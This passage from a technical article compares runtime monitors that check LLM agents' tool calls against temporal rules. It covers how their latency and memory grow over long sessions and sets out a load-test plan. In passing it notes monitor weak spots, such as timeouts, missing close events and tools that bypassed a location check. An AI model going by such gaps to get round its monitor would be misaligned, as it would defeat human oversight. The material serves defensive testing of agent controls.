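| System | What it uses to check a new call | How this grows during a session |
|---|---|---|
| MonPoly | Stored relations | With the values the rule must remember |
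| Agent-C | The whole trace, as a logical formula | By one more condition per call |
| AgentLTL | The trace so far | With every call |
| ContrAgent | The state of an automaton, counters and named values | The automaton has a fixed size |

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, keeps the whole trace. Before a new call runs, Agent-C adds the call to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula, and passes the formula to Z3, an automatic solver. Z3 determines whether any continuation of the trace can still satisfy the rules. A rule may therefore require a later call, although it can't refer to that call's output. The solver can reuse work from earlier checks, but the formula gains a condition with every call and would have 100,000 conditions at the end of the invented session.

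With Qwen3-32B, harmless tasks took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C and 333 seconds without restrictions, an increase of 44%. Tasks with malicious users took 50 seconds instead of 28. The extra time also includes text the model regenerated after rejected calls, and it may reflect longer conversations. A per-task average can't show whether the fiftieth check took longer than the first. GPU memory rose by about 2 GB, but a solver normally runs on the CPU and uses system memory, so that figure doesn't measure how much memory the stored trace used.

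The experiments gave the solver up to two minutes per check. Agent-C permits a call only if the solver confirms that the formula can be satisfied, so it rejects the call if the check times out. If such a system became too slow late in a session, the first visible sign could be that it starts refusing compliant calls.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, describe a system that evaluates its rules on the trace so far before each tool call. For a rule that begins "for every file", it first collects all the file names from the trace and then checks the rule separately for each. If every check reads the trace from the start, a session of n calls requires reading

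n × (n + 1) / 2

recorded steps for a rule without variables. That is 1,275 steps for 50 calls and about five billion for 100,000. R2 would be much slower. At the last event of the invented session, there are 20,000 file names to check against 100,000 steps, or two billion steps for a single verdict. At 10 nanoseconds per step, the agent would wait 20 seconds. Checking only the file in the pending call would reduce this to a millisecond, and a monitor with a stored relation needs just one lookup.

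In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) avoid this growth by compiling each rule into a finite automaton before the session starts. At each call, their system ContrAgent checks which of the rule's conditions are true and advances the automaton one step. They report per-call latency orders of magnitude below that of the systems they compared it with. Those systems include language models acting as judges, so the comparison does not show how fast ContrAgent is relative to MonPoly.

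ContrAgent's rules are propositional. A condition can compare an argument with a remembered value or a list of allowed values, but a rule can't begin "for every file". Separate automata for each file could express R2, but there would be 20,000 of them by the end of the invented session.

Kekatos and colleagues also describe Maris, which calls MonPoly from inside a running system of agents. This is closer to live use than their own replays. Maris was evaluated on three applications, with 20 artificial queries each. These tests can show that the connection works, but they provide little evidence of how the monitor behaves after running for two days.

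### Counting events and values in one's own sessions

Even the longest of these test sessions are much shorter than the invented session of 100,000 events. Elkoussy and Perez's tasks need between 2 and 50 tool calls, and τ-bench conversations average about seven user messages. The invented session is 2,000 times as long as a 50-call task.

Session length also depends on the model. The model that Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned averaged 50.5 tool calls per task before training and 9.1 afterwards on the same benchmark, and it solved many more tasks after training. They found that before training it had often cycled through its tools without making progress. Such loops add many events but few new values, so the number of calls per session is not enough to size a monitor.

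The operator should instead take several recorded sessions and count, for each rule:

- the events that the rule refers to
- the distinct values, or distinct pairs for a rule like R4
- the entries that arrive in the busiest period as long as the rule's time window
- the largest number of obligations or permissions open at the same time

The logs must contain enough information for this. Kekatos and colleagues could recover a recipient or payee in 39% of AgentDojo runs and 58% of STAC chains. They propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the tool, the object, the recipient and the session. These five fields are enough for the counts above, as long as the log contains complete tool results. A log that keeps only the first ten addresses of a directory result would greatly understate the resources R1 needs.

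### Varying one quantity at a time

If one simply replays longer and longer sessions, the number of events, distinct values and open obligations all increase together, and it is hard to tell which of them slows the monitor down. A generated trace can change them separately. For R2, three series of runs would look like this:

| Series | Events | Distinct files | Files open at once | Expected relation size |
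|---|---|---|---|---|
| More distinct files | 100,000 | 1,000; 5,000; 20,000 | 40 | 40 |
| More repeats | 50,000; 200,000; 800,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 40 |
| More open files | 100,000 | 20,000 | 40; 400; 4,000 | 40; 400; 4,000 |

The generator opens and closes each file at least once and fills the remaining events with writes to open files. In the first series, the basic form of DejaVu would use more memory with each run because its list of names grows. The second series shows which systems reread the trace at each call, because their latency rises even though the monitor has nothing new to store.

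The STAC log repeated 50 times resembles the second series but not the other two, where R2's memory and latency overhead is most likely to appear.

Generated values should look like real ones. If the files open at any time always have consecutive numbers, a BDD-based monitor will seem better than it is, as in DejaVu's 2017 experiments. The generator should therefore choose at random which files to close. Names should also be as long as real file paths.

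Before measuring anything, one should check the monitor's verdicts against a short script that keeps the same relations as ordinary sets. The script may be too slow or too simple for live use, but it is easy to verify. It also helps to compare the contents of the relations. When Kekatos and colleagues first classified AgentDojo's tools by name, they treated any name containing "ack" as an approval. This matched every tool with "slack" in its name, including one that invites users to a chat workspace. The 595 calls to these tools counted as approvals and hid later violations in the same runs. In a load test, the same mistake would fill a relation with incorrect entries.

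Randomly generated traces also expose errors that hand-written ones miss. In the mission study, the monitor passed all 18 hand-written traces, but when the researchers varied them at random, it refused all 33 legitimate requests to open a data connection. One part of the monitor looked up permissions by the destination's security domain and another by the partner's name, so the entries never matched.

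### Measuring state and latency

If the monitor can't report the number of entries in each stored relation, one can measure the process's memory and subtract the memory it uses on an empty log. A run with 200,000 names adds about 20 MB, which is easy to see and works out to about 100 bytes per name.

To measure latency, the test program sends one event, waits for the verdict and records how long it took. The test doesn't have to run for 48 hours, because MonPoly and similar monitors read the time from the events' time stamps.

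The results should be divided into blocks of, say, 1,000 consecutive events. One plot should show each block's median, 99th-percentile and worst latency against the number of distinct values seen so far, and a second should show them against the size of the relation. If the median doubles whenever the relation doubles, the monitor probably scans the whole relation at each event. With a good index, the median should barely change as the relation grows.

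The worst latency needs its own curve because percentiles can miss rare pauses. In a run of 100,000 events, 100 are slower than the 99.9th percentile. DejaVu with 10 bits per file would pause about 20 times in the invented session to collect unused names, so even that percentile could miss every pause. The test program should record which event was the slowest and repeat the run. If the same event is slow again, the monitor is probably the cause, but if the slowest event changes each time, another program on the computer may have interfered.

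For a service with many sessions, the final runs should use the same number of concurrent monitors as the service will, because monitors compete for memory and processor time.

### Bursts and missing events

Typical sessions rarely contain the event that causes the longest wait, so one run should include a burst, such as a directory lookup that returns 10,000 addresses. If the log splits this result into 10,000 steps, as it would for DejaVu, the monitor must process them all before it can check the agent's next call. This takes 50 milliseconds at 5 microseconds per step, and 50 seconds at 5 milliseconds per step.

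The test program must start its clock when an event arrives so that the latency includes this waiting time. If the clock starts only when the monitor begins to process the event, the program will record 10,000 latencies of 5 milliseconds and miss the 50 seconds.

Another run should omit 10% of the close events. Under R2, the relation should then hold about 2,000 leaked names at the end of the invented session. This run tests how soon the operator's own checks detect the leak and whether the monitor stays fast enough until someone repairs it.

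Testing each tool can also reveal missing events before they cause a leak. In the mission study, three of the tools that could store a medical record bypassed the monitor's location check. The researchers fixed this and added a test that tries to store a record in a forbidden place with every such tool. For R2, a similar test would open a file, close or rename it with each available tool, and check that the right event reaches the monitor every time. This test takes a few dozen events and should run again whenever someone adds a tool.

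### Comparing the delay with a tool call

The acceptable latency depends on how long the tool call takes. A 5-millisecond check adds 2.5% to a 200-millisecond web request, but it makes a 1-millisecond file read take six times as long. Over the hypothetical 48-hour session, 100,000 such checks add a little over eight minutes.

The average delay will therefore rarely matter for a single agent, but a long pause can make a tool call fail, because many programs cancel calls after a fixed time. If the time-out is 30 seconds, the 50-second burst above makes the next call fail, and the agent may then repeat it. Setting two limits before testing makes sense, such as 5% of the tool's usual time for the median delay and half the time-out for the worst case.

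The next table lists the results that should prompt a closer look.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Latency rises with the number of events although the values and open obligations stay the same | The monitor reads the trace again at each call |
| Memory rises with distinct values while the relation stays level | A lookup table keeps names that the rule no longer needs |
| The relation has more entries than there are distinct values | The rule stores pairs, or repeated events add separate entries |
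| The median is level but the worst latency rises | The monitor sometimes cleans up many entries at once |
| Calls wait long after a burst although each step is fast | The log splits one result into too many steps |
| The relation doesn't shrink after the last close event | Close events are missing or name the file differently |
| The relation stays almost empty throughout | The log or its conversion leaves out the values |

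An empty relation is easy to mistake for success because it gives the lowest latency and memory use. Every run should end with a check that the largest relation had the expected size.

### A test plan for R1 to R4

The following plan uses one main series and one special run for each rule.

| Rule | What changes | What stays the same | Expected largest relation | Special run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
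| R1 | Addresses from the directory: 500; 5,000; 50,000 | 20,000 sends | One entry per directory address | One lookup returns 50,000 addresses |
| R2 | Files open at once: 40; 400; 4,000 | 20,000 distinct files | One entry per open file | 10% of close events are missing |
| R3 | Approvals per account: 1; 10; 1,000 | 50 accounts | 50 entries | No events for 25 hours |
| R4 | Granted pairs: 1,000; 10,000; 50,000 | 1,000 files and 100 recipients | One entry per pair | One call grants 50,000 pairs |

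For R1, some of the sends should go to addresses that no lookup has returned. The monitor must report these sends as violations without adding their addresses to the relation. If the relation grows with these sends, the monitor is storing more than the rule needs. Repeating a lookup should also leave the relation unchanged. Checking a send to a known address should take the monitor about as long with 50,000 stored addresses as with 500.

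The R2 runs should end by closing every open file. The relation must then be empty, even if the process doesn't return its memory to the operating system.

The R3 series checks that repeated approvals don't add entries. If the relation reaches 50,000 entries when each account has 1,000 approvals, the monitor is keeping every time stamp instead of only the latest. A transfer one minute before the 24 hours end must pass, and one a minute after must fail. After 25 hours without events, all approvals have expired, and the latency of the next event shows how long the monitor takes to delete them.

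Fifty entries are too few to show that delay. Another run can approve 10,000 different accounts, spread evenly over ten days. The relation should grow to about 1,000 entries on the first day and then stay at that size. If it keeps growing, either the monitor isn't deleting expired entries or the timestamps aren't advancing.

For R4, the plot should show state and latency against the number of granted pairs instead of the number of distinct values. All three runs contain the same 1,100 files and recipients, so a plot against distinct values would put the results for 1,000 and 50,000 pairs at the same horizontal position. For a BDD-based monitor, the generator should choose the 50,000 pairs at random from the 100,000 possible ones. Granting all 100,000 would be too easy a test because the diagram for that relation is very small.

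The single call that grants 50,000 pairs should run twice, once with an empty relation and once with 50,000 other pairs already stored. If the second run takes much longer, the monitor is probably rebuilding the whole relation instead of just adding the new pairs. Revoking the pairs one at a time then tests deletion, and a check halfway through should find exactly half of them left.
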